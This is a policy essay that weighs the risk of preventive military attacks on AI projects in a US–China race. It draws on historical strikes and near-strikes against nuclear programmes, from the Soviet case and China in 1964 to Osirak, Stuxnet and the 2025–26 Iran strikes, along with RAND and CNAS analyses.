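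Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another guide to the size of the lead, since several of the best are Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested hacking ability and found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests in Moonshot's own benchmarks.

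Public benchmarks may understate how far behind the trailing models are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. None of these comparisons covers models that companies keep for internal use. If recursive self-improvement began inside one company, that company's lead could grow for some time before outside tests showed it.

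### What closes a gap

A country that is behind can catch up by spying, using leaked models, finding better ways to train on older hardware, or distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the ease of catching up as one of the main unknowns in AI policy. Distillation usually depends on access to the stronger model, so a leader could make it much harder by no longer selling access. Theft would still be possible, and some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

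A stolen model is less useful to a country with few chips. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. The American advantage in chips might therefore outlast any advantage in models.

In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. A government with this plan would want to spy on American laboratories and would gain little by attacking them.

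### Turning capability into power

Jacob Stokes makes a related point in *Superpowers and AGI*, his August 2026 report for CNAS. The first state to build AGI would not automatically dominate the other. It would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes there might be none. He describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

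1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over the information that people around the world receive
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI stops doing what its makers want
5. political effects that follow from the other changes.

Building AGI first could leave a state weaker than before, for instance if it lost control of its own systems, or it could give the state a lasting lead. A RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead, in which a country uses AI to earn more and reinvests the earnings in better AI.

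Military power would probably come more slowly than new ideas. Fearon's example is a brilliant design for drone swarms, which would still need factories, production lines and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. A slow shift is less dangerous in the bargaining model, but it would also give a frightened rival more time to attack.

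### What rivals believe about the lead

Rivals would act on their beliefs about an AI lead, right or wrong. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. Even if Fearon is right about submarines and missiles, a government that disagreed with him might still bomb a data center.

States could fear a disarming strike long before anyone could carry one out. The leading state would need to be almost certain of success before striking, since a single surviving submarine could destroy its cities. Its rival could have reason to act on much weaker evidence. In the earlier 40-point example, a probability of just over a quarter was enough. Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons, but Chinese leaders would be taking a large risk if they counted on that.

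False fears could also make a crisis more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that nuclear powers worried about losing their weapons may move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. Pimpale expects governments to respond this way before the satellites and interceptors he describes are finished. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he too worries about a crisis in which each state fears the other will strike first.

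Rendall and colleagues think disbelief, by contrast, may make preventive war less likely. They expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Even if the threat were real, a government that never believed in it would not start a war over it, though it might learn too late that its deterrent no longer worked.

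## What attacks on nuclear programmes show

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from getting too far ahead. The closest precedents involve nuclear programmes. Since 1941, governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to destroy a rival's programme before it produced a bomb, and they have decided to attack in some cases but not in others.

### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

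Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. American officials feared that the Soviet Union, which already had the larger army in Europe, would soon be able to destroy American cities.

Between 1945 and 1948, Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic weapons, though he did not call for a surprise attack. He expected the Soviet Union to give way, but thought the West had to be willing to carry out the threat, because a war then would be less terrible than one after both sides had the bomb. He later denied having held this view, then acknowledged it in a BBC interview in 1959.

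Some American officials went further. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned his speech, and the Air Force soon suspended the head of its Air War College for similar remarks. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of that year, had already rejected preventive war. It argued that many Americans would find such a war repugnant, and that atomic bombing alone would probably neither make Moscow surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning most of Europe and Asia. The monopoly had also been weaker than it looked, since in 1947 the United States had only a dozen or so bombs. By the end of 1954 the Eisenhower administration had formally ruled out preventive war.

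### China, 1963 to 1964

The United States came closer to attacking China's programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would endanger the American position in Asia. An adviser recalled that Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy also mused aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities.

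In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Secretary of Defense a list of options for dealing with China's nuclear programme, ranging from propaganda and blockades to sabotage by Taiwanese agents, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called the use of overt force unrealistic. China might retaliate, and it might not keep to a nuclear test ban it had been forced to sign. The Chiefs thought an attack would work better with Soviet cooperation, which Kennedy already wanted. His envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject with Nikita Khrushchev in July. Khrushchev was not interested and said that having the bomb would make China "more restrained".

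Taiwan's security chief proposed a commando raid instead. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to Baotou, a suspected reactor site deep inside China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier.

Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded in a first study that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, and because China would want a bomb mainly to deter an attack. In April 1964 he finished a second study, on attacking China's nuclear facilities. He estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. The attack might also miss facilities that American intelligence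 had not found, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Johnson and his advisers still hoped for a joint operation with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

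Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the matter, though the presidential election a few weeks away probably had some influence too. Robert Johnson's work also weakened the case for attacking by persuading some officials that the coming shift in power would be small. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy, who had leaned towards an attack, thought Johnson's work understated the political consequences.

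The CIA wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which analysts knew about but believed was behind schedule. An American raid on Baotou alone would have left intact the plant that was making the bomb's uranium.

### China again, 1969

In 1969, during a border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear facilities. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had few ways to deliver one to Soviet cities. The Nixon administration did not encourage an attack, and by October the Soviet and Chinese governments were holding talks about the border.

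Historians disagree about whether Moscow was planning an attack or trying to frighten China into negotiating. The political scientist Fuhrmann, who surveys such cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, judges that Moscow seriously considered an attack. If so, both superpowers considered bombing China's programme, each asked the other for support, and neither went ahead without it.

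### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had fought Israel in earlier wars, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused "another Holocaust". According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel also argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have caused a meltdown. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate.

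Scholars disagree about whether the raid gained any time. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. It also forced Iraq to take a slower, harder technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

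The raid's effect depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. It may have gained Israel years if he would have sought weapons anyway, but if not, it gave him a reason to start seeking them.

The covert programme was also much harder to bomb. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft hit many Iraqi nuclear sites but not others, because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. UN inspectors found and dismantled those remaining sites after the war.

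The raid on Syria had a clearer result. In 2007 Israel discovered a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because attacking a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor alone that September. Few leaders condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built another reactor. The civil war that began in 2011 would probably have stopped the project anyway, so the raid's lasting effect is uncertain.

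These were favourable targets because in both countries the programme depended on a single reactor that was not yet running. If an attacker waits for stronger evidence of a weapons programme, the programme may no longer depend on a single building.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in about 2009 and 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted building it. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the worm probably entered on USB drives or contractors' equipment. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing operators normal readings.

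Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. American officials privately estimated that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing.

Stuxnet shows that a state can physically damage a well-guarded project without killing anyone or starting a war. But the worm spread to computers outside Iran, where security researchers found it in 2010. Iran could then clean its systems and look for similar attacks.

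### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined near the end of the 12-day war. Both feared that Iran was close to a bomb. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. It has always denied wanting a bomb.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but officials gave very different estimates of the delay. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, a classified American assessment put the delay at "maybe a few months", while the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said rebuilding would take years. Both could be right because, as CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* points out, the time needed to rebuild the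 programme is different from the time needed to get one weapon. Iran could build a bomb without restoring all its plants if it kept its uranium and had somewhere to enrich it further.

The most useful estimates come from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story published by the Miami Herald in May 2026. Before the June 2025 strikes, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, so by their estimates the strikes added about six months.

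On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. President Trump presented stopping an Iranian bomb as a main reason for the war, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two months later the estimate of nine months to a year had not changed. American forces had aimed mostly at conventional military targets, and few nuclear targets remained that they could easily destroy. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of the programme, told Reuters that Iran probably kept its uranium in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The United States had considered sending troops to seize the uranium.

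The estimates are of how long Iran would take to build a bomb once it decided to. By November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes, Iran was not known to have one. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, as the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports. Iran may have chosen not to try to build a bomb, or it may be working on one in secret.

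The strikes have made Iran's nuclear programme much harder to monitor. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into any of the bombed sites and refuses to discuss inspections while Trump threatens further attacks. The agency cannot confirm where Iran's enriched uranium is. Its inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

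Iran may also want a bomb more than it did before. American intelligence agencies think the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in one than his father was, according to a New York Times report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the elder Khamenei, said he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. This resembles what happened in Iraq after 1981, though a stronger wish for a bomb does not mean Iran has started a programme to build one.

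The delay may be longer than the official estimates. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. The former inspector David Albright says that although knowledge can't be bombed, "know-how certainly can be destroyed", and he believes the killings make it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

The war also hurt the attackers badly. Iran blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. Six months into the war, the strait was still disrupted and American military stockpiles were running down (Ben Ari, 2026, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*).

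### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Three things made a state more likely to do either: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and conflicting foreign policy interests.

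The link between past violent conflict and attacks on nuclear programmes was statistically strong, and a 2020 reproduction using Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code got the same result. That rules out a calculation error, but it cannot show that past conflict causes attacks.

States carried out only 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. The attack came in 2025, a year after Israel and Iran had exchanged missile strikes, so that reason no longer applied. Their doubts about what an attack would achieve have held up better. They warned that Iran had spread out its facilities,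 might have secret ones and could rebuild without foreign help.

The predictors are mixed for the United States and China. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and their interests conflict. China is autocratic, but the United States, which leads in AI, is not. Fuhrmann notes that every non-nuclear state that has been struck was undemocratic. But a Chinese government deciding whether to bomb an American data center may not consider a democracy less threatening.

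### Do attackers avoid targets that can hit back?

A simple reading of the record is that states strike weak, non-nuclear targets and leave alone those able to retaliate. The table compares the main cases and two near-attacks. India considered several times in the 1980s whether to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994.

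| Target | What the attacker had to fear | Decision | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Loss of Western Europe, later nuclear retaliation | No attack | None |
| China, 1963–64 | Attacks on Taiwan and US bases | No attack | None |
| China, 1969 | A long war and a few nuclear weapons | No attack | None |
| Iraq, 1981 | Little, since Iraq was fighting Iran | Air strike | Disputed |
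| Pakistan, 1980s | War and foreign condemnation | No attack | None |
| North Korea, 1994 | A second Korean War | No attack | Several years, through a deal |
| Syria, 2007 | Limited retaliation | Air strike | No known rebuilding |
| Iran, about 2009–10 | Cyberattacks in return | Stuxnet | Up to two years, disputed |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Missiles and closure of the Strait of Hormuz | Air strikes and war | About six months on the time needed for a bomb |

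The reading holds for nuclear retaliation, with one small exception. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear weapons programme. The missiles missed by a wide margin, and a US-led coalition was already bombing Iraq heavily.

The threat of conventional retaliation deters attack less reliably than the threat of nuclear retaliation. China in 1964 and Pakistan in the early 1980s had no nuclear weapons, but fear of a wider war still helped protect them. Iran could hit back harder than Iraq or Syria, but Israel and the United States still attacked it.

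Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This seems to contradict the cases in which leaders gave those reasons for holding back. One explanation may be that the study counts attacks that states considered as well as those they carried out, so it would still include a case in which fear of retaliation stopped an attack only after serious planning. The study also leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attackers.

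The United States and China both have nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. No state has ever bombed the nuclear programme of a rival with such weapons. But there have been few serious opportunities to do so, and the attacker would usually have gained little, because the rival already had its bombs.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI projects have some of the weaknesses of nuclear programmes. Large data centres may be easier to find than China's nuclear plants were in the early 1960s. But as the mistake over Baotou shows, a state can find a building without knowing what it is for.

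Nuclear and AI projects both depend on scarce inputs. Germany's wartime nuclear work relied on heavy water from one plant in Norway. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, bombing in 1943 set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI. An attack can also frighten off suppliers, as when France refused to help Iraq's programme after the Osirak raid. Losing suppliers would matter more to China than to the United States, which controls much of the chip supply with its allies.

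The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. A government whose data centres had been bombed would have the same reasons to hide and protect the next ones.

### Where the comparison fails

Large data centers may have many more civilian users than the nuclear sites at Osirak and Bushehr had when they were attacked. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under IAEA safeguards, and Bushehr was an unfinished Iranian power plant that Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s. Neither was in daily use by millions of people. A large data center might serve hospitals, banks and foreign companies, including some from the attacking country. There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA to check whether a commercial data center has switched to military work.

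The results of AI work are also much easier to copy. Iran appears to have saved its uranium by putting it in tunnels, but it has only one stockpile. A trained model is a file, and its owner can keep copies in many places. Bombing could destroy the chips needed to run the model, but would probably not destroy every copy.

Governments ran the nuclear programmes in these cases, so they could agree to stop them. North Korea froze its plutonium production under the 1994 deal. A government that gave in to a threat over AI would have to make private companies obey. Some of these companies' data centres are in other countries, where an attacker could hit them without bombing the companies' home country. Iran struck data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 war.

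A nuclear test is easy to recognise, and it usually ends the debate about a preventive attack. American officials kept discussing strikes on China for some months after its first test in October 1964, but the most senior of them had accepted its bomb. AI development has no comparable event, so a frightened rival might attack too early because it could not tell how far a project had got, or wait for a clear sign that never came.

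The stakes for a rival may differ even more. A first bomb protects its owner from invasion but does not let it disarm everyone else. Lyndon Johnson could tolerate a Chinese bomb because the United States remained far stronger. If an AI monopoly would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, the rival could not assume that the monopoly would be tolerable, so American restraint in 1964 is weak evidence of how that rival would act.

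A short delay could also matter more in AI than it has in nuclear programmes. Six months was a small gain from a war with Iran, which could wait and try again. Between the United States and China, a six-month delay could erase most of a seven-month lead in AI. The attacker would benefit only if its own data centers survived the retaliation.

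## How likely a preventive attack over AI is

There is no known preventive attack on an AI project, so nobody can estimate the odds from past cases. Researchers have instead asked what would make a government attack and how likely that is, and their answers differ widely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to sabotage any rival that seems about to reach superintelligence alone. Burdette and Demelash concluded in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the probability of war is low.

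That was a working paper, dated May 2025. RAND published a revised version later that year as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The working paper considers how continued rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states. It does not forecast the technology itself.

### The conditions for an attack

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes the framework from the RAND version. A preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will expose it to a hostile rival, and believes that force is a cost-effective way to stop the shift. Four variables matter:

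1. what kind of shift in power leaders expect
2. how well the available forms of attack would work
3. what those attacks would cost
4. how far leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first state's lead will last. Clark points out that if AI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that was behind might feel it had time to catch up. Intelligence recursion would be more dangerous because it could change the military balance before anyone had adapted.

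How well an attack would work depends partly on how concentrated AI development is. If AGI requires a few enormous data centers, an attacker has only a few targets to hit. According to Clark, the RAND study therefore recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers. But Katzke and Futerman think that extreme security against spies, such as cutting a project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely, would probably concentrate the work and make it more vulnerable to a single attack. Rendall and colleagues suspect that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible at all.

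Retaliation is the greatest likely danger to an attacker. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. An attacker could use conventional weapons or hacking in the hope of a milder response. Katzke and Futerman think this option might make an attack more likely, since leaders would see less risk of full-scale retaliation. But leaders could underestimate that risk. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim might see an attack as a bigger escalation than the attacker intended.

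The fourth variable covers both war and the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands. A government that expects war or such demands has less to lose by attacking now. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubts that China would trust American promises, because the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests. American rhetoric gives China another reason for distrust. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

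Even a dominant United States might leave China alone. Delaney notes that a confrontation could divert resources from very rapid economic growth and sacrifice gains from trade. It would also put American cities at risk if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived. These reasons for restraint would reassure Chinese leaders only if they expected Washington to see its interests the same way.

According to the passage that Clark quotes from the RAND study's conclusion, leaders might gamble on war if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, that the enemies who gained from this were committed to destroying them, and that force could prevent the shift without a general war. The low estimate of war makes sense if all three beliefs are necessary, since a government that doubted any one of them would probably hold back.

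Katzke and Futerman reach a more alarming conclusion largely because they assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. The two papers therefore disagree less about what a frightened government would do than about how likely a government is to become that frightened. Even a low probability of an attack would be serious, because the states concerned have nuclear weapons.

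### Keeping a monopoly and preventing one

Burdette and Demelash drew on three scenarios and found that a state appears more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This finding is relative, so both kinds of war could be very unlikely, with chances of 2 percent and 1 percent, for example.

The working paper made this comparison between preventive wars, but *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* makes it between preventive attacks, while still describing the probability of war as low. The change is small but useful, because an attack need not lead to war. Neither Israel's raid on Osirak nor Stuxnet did. Sabotage over AI could be much more likely than war.

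The four variables suggest that the state leading in AI might be the greater danger, although most other writing on the subject focuses on the risk of a desperate China attacking an American project. A state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, while a state that was behind would have to act on a forecast. The leader might also have better cyberweapons and defences, which would make an attack more effective and retaliation less damaging.

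The nuclear record mostly fits. Israel had the only nuclear weapons in its region when it bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, so it was trying to keep a monopoly. Britain attacked the heavy water plant in Norway to stop Germany from getting the bomb first, but this was during a war. But the United States did not use force to keep its atomic monopoly in the 1940s.

The leading state also has less to fear than a state facing someone else's monopoly. If a rival catches up, the leading state still has its own AGI and nuclear weapons, and it can try export controls before attacking. The finding is plausible, but it depends on the leading state's better chances of success outweighing its weaker motive. If it is right, the danger of a preventive attack would continue after one state won the race, and that state would be the more likely attacker.

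### Three ways a race might avoid war

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing for superintelligence runs a significant risk of great-power conflict unless its rivals do not understand the technology, it can hide the project, or its rivals believe they can win. Each exception holds to some extent in late 2026.

Chinese leaders take AI seriously, but it is less clear that they expect superintelligence. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that scaling up language models will lead to it.

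Katzke and Futerman reply that if rivals are unaware, the United States has no reason to race, because the case for racing assumes that rivals are racing too. This answers people who want to race only in self-defence. But American companies also compete with one another for profit, and a president who wants his country "to dominate the future" has a reason to race even if China has no project. So an American project could go ahead while Chinese leaders were still sceptical, and they might change their minds quickly once they saw results.

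Secrecy offers less protection. Katzke and Futerman note that a rival could detect a project from signs such as its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers' activity, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. But a company can hide what happens inside a data center, and companies already keep some models for internal use. A rival would probably know that a large project existed but not how far it had got. This could be more dangerous than complete secrecy, because the rival government may assume that the project is close to succeeding.

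Better security might provoke an attack. If spies can get in, rivals can use stolen research to keep pace, and the leader gains little by racing. Katzke and Futerman think rivals who can't steal the research may turn to force instead.

The best reason at present to think an attack unlikely is that the race is close. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, although China has far fewer advanced chips. Katzke and Futerman think China would hold back only in a race so tight that the United States had to put nearly everything into speed, with no margin left for safety. That seems too strict, because China needs only to expect to finish close enough behind that the winner cannot exploit the lead. Delaney gives this as a reason why China might not attack, since it may count on following fast and on stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But he adds that China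 might have too few chips to compete even with the same models.

Russia has no such reason for confidence. Delaney suggests that Russia may have a stronger motive than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. Most discussions of the race leave Russia out, even though it has a large nuclear arsenal and is well behind in AI.

China's confidence could also disappear quickly, because a gap of a few months would no longer look small if it became evident that a rival's leading AIs were undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted some danger of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do the same to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's intelligence explosion were evident.

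### The odds of sabotage short of war

Delaney is one of the few writers to put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to bring near-total loss of power, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. The chance of both is therefore 42 percent.

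This is one researcher's informed guess, and it applies to a future in which the United States is on course to build superintelligence without an equal. Delaney counts actions ranging from cyberattacks through covert sabotage, assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes to nuclear weapons, so his figure is not an estimate of the chance of war. He thinks the likelihood falls greatly as the actions become more severe. States already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas bombing a rival great power's civilian AI projects would be far outside accepted behaviour. Delaney could therefore be right that sabotage is nearly as likely as not, and Burdette and Demelash could also be right that war is unlikely.

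The 60 percent may still be too high. China would be most willing to use the mildest methods, but they may not cause six months of delay. Stuxnet was an exceptionally sophisticated attack on a much smaller programme, and experts still dispute how much it delayed that programme. Missile strikes might cause a longer delay, but China would have far more reason to fear the response. Delaney himself thinks the Chinese government might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin an attack.

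At least one war game suggests a higher risk. Katzke and Futerman cite a game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the runners-up in a race regularly entered direct military conflict. The game's designers reasoned that a state that was behind would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its autonomy from the winner. However, players do not risk their own cities, and they have to accept that the technology is radically transformative, which a real leader might doubt. The game can therefore show how a war might start, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is.

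### Taiwan

An attack on AI infrastructure may be most likely during a war that began for other reasons. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen these tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Delaney adds that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

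The nuclear record supports him, since almost all the attacks on nuclear programmes up to 2007 came in wartime. A government already at war does not give up peace by attacking, and it has already accepted some risk of escalation. Data centers have also become wartime targets. Those that Iran struck in the Gulf in March 2026 belonged to Amazon, an American company.

A preventive attack could target Taiwan's chip factories. Katzke and Futerman list chip factories and data centers among the places a rival might strike to stop an American project. China could damage or blockade Taiwan's factories without attacking American territory. But chips already installed in American data centers would keep working, so this would do little to stop a project that was almost finished. It could also draw the United States into a war to defend Taiwan.

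A war over Taiwan would probably have several causes, and historians might never agree on how much AI had mattered. An AI race could therefore make war more likely even if no government attacked solely to stop an AI monopoly. An estimate that covers only deliberate preventive attacks would leave out this risk.

### Rehearsing an American intervention

The United States could also be the attacker. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of CNAS recommended that officials run a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington "might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project.

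Press coverage focused on military strikes. According to that coverage, Stokes wrote that China might reach AGI first, or come close, through an unexpected breakthrough, and pointed to Chinese advances in robotics. If that happened, Stokes wrote, the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. It might even strike before China had AGI. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with which weapons.

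The formal recommendation is only to hold an exercise, not to attack, and "intervene" could also mean sabotage or cutting off supplies. In the same list, CNAS recommends that Washington set up diplomatic channels with China on AI and make sure that AGI is on their agenda. It also recommends preparing to steal or copy Chinese AGI, which would be an alternative to destroying it.

There is a good case for such an exercise. Robert Johnson's studies weakened the case for bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1964, and officials who worked through a strike on Chinese data centers might likewise learn, before a crisis, that it would achieve little. They might also find that they could not tell when to act. CNAS warns that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable, so there might be no clear moment at which China was about to succeed.

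But if Beijing found out, it could take the exercise as preparation for an attack. It would then have more reason to hide and protect its data centers, and to think conflict was inevitable. Armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, so one exercise would probably be a weak signal. An open American debate about bombing Chinese data centers could alarm Beijing more.

The exercise should also cover the case that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, in which the United States already has AGI and China is catching up. American officials may find it easier to imagine responding desperately to a Chinese breakthrough than attacking to protect their own lead. If the exercise tested only a Chinese breakthrough, they would be less prepared for the temptation they are more likely to face.

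### Whether convincing leaders makes attack more likely

If leaders are most likely to attack when they believe AGI will be decisive, then persuading them of its importance may make war more likely. Clark describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can inform policymakers fully, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI turns out to be stabilising. He thinks most people would immediately choose to inform policymakers, but that this does not fully resolve the problem.

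Some evidence for the effect comes from *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought that AGI gave an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The RAND framework would predict this result, although an aggressive response need not mean an attack, and people who are already hawkish may also be more likely to believe in first-mover advantages.

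The likelihood of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. The most dangerous belief is that the first state to build superintelligence will both control it and dominate everyone else. A leader who thinks superintelligence might escape anyone's control has less reason to race for it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that adding risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

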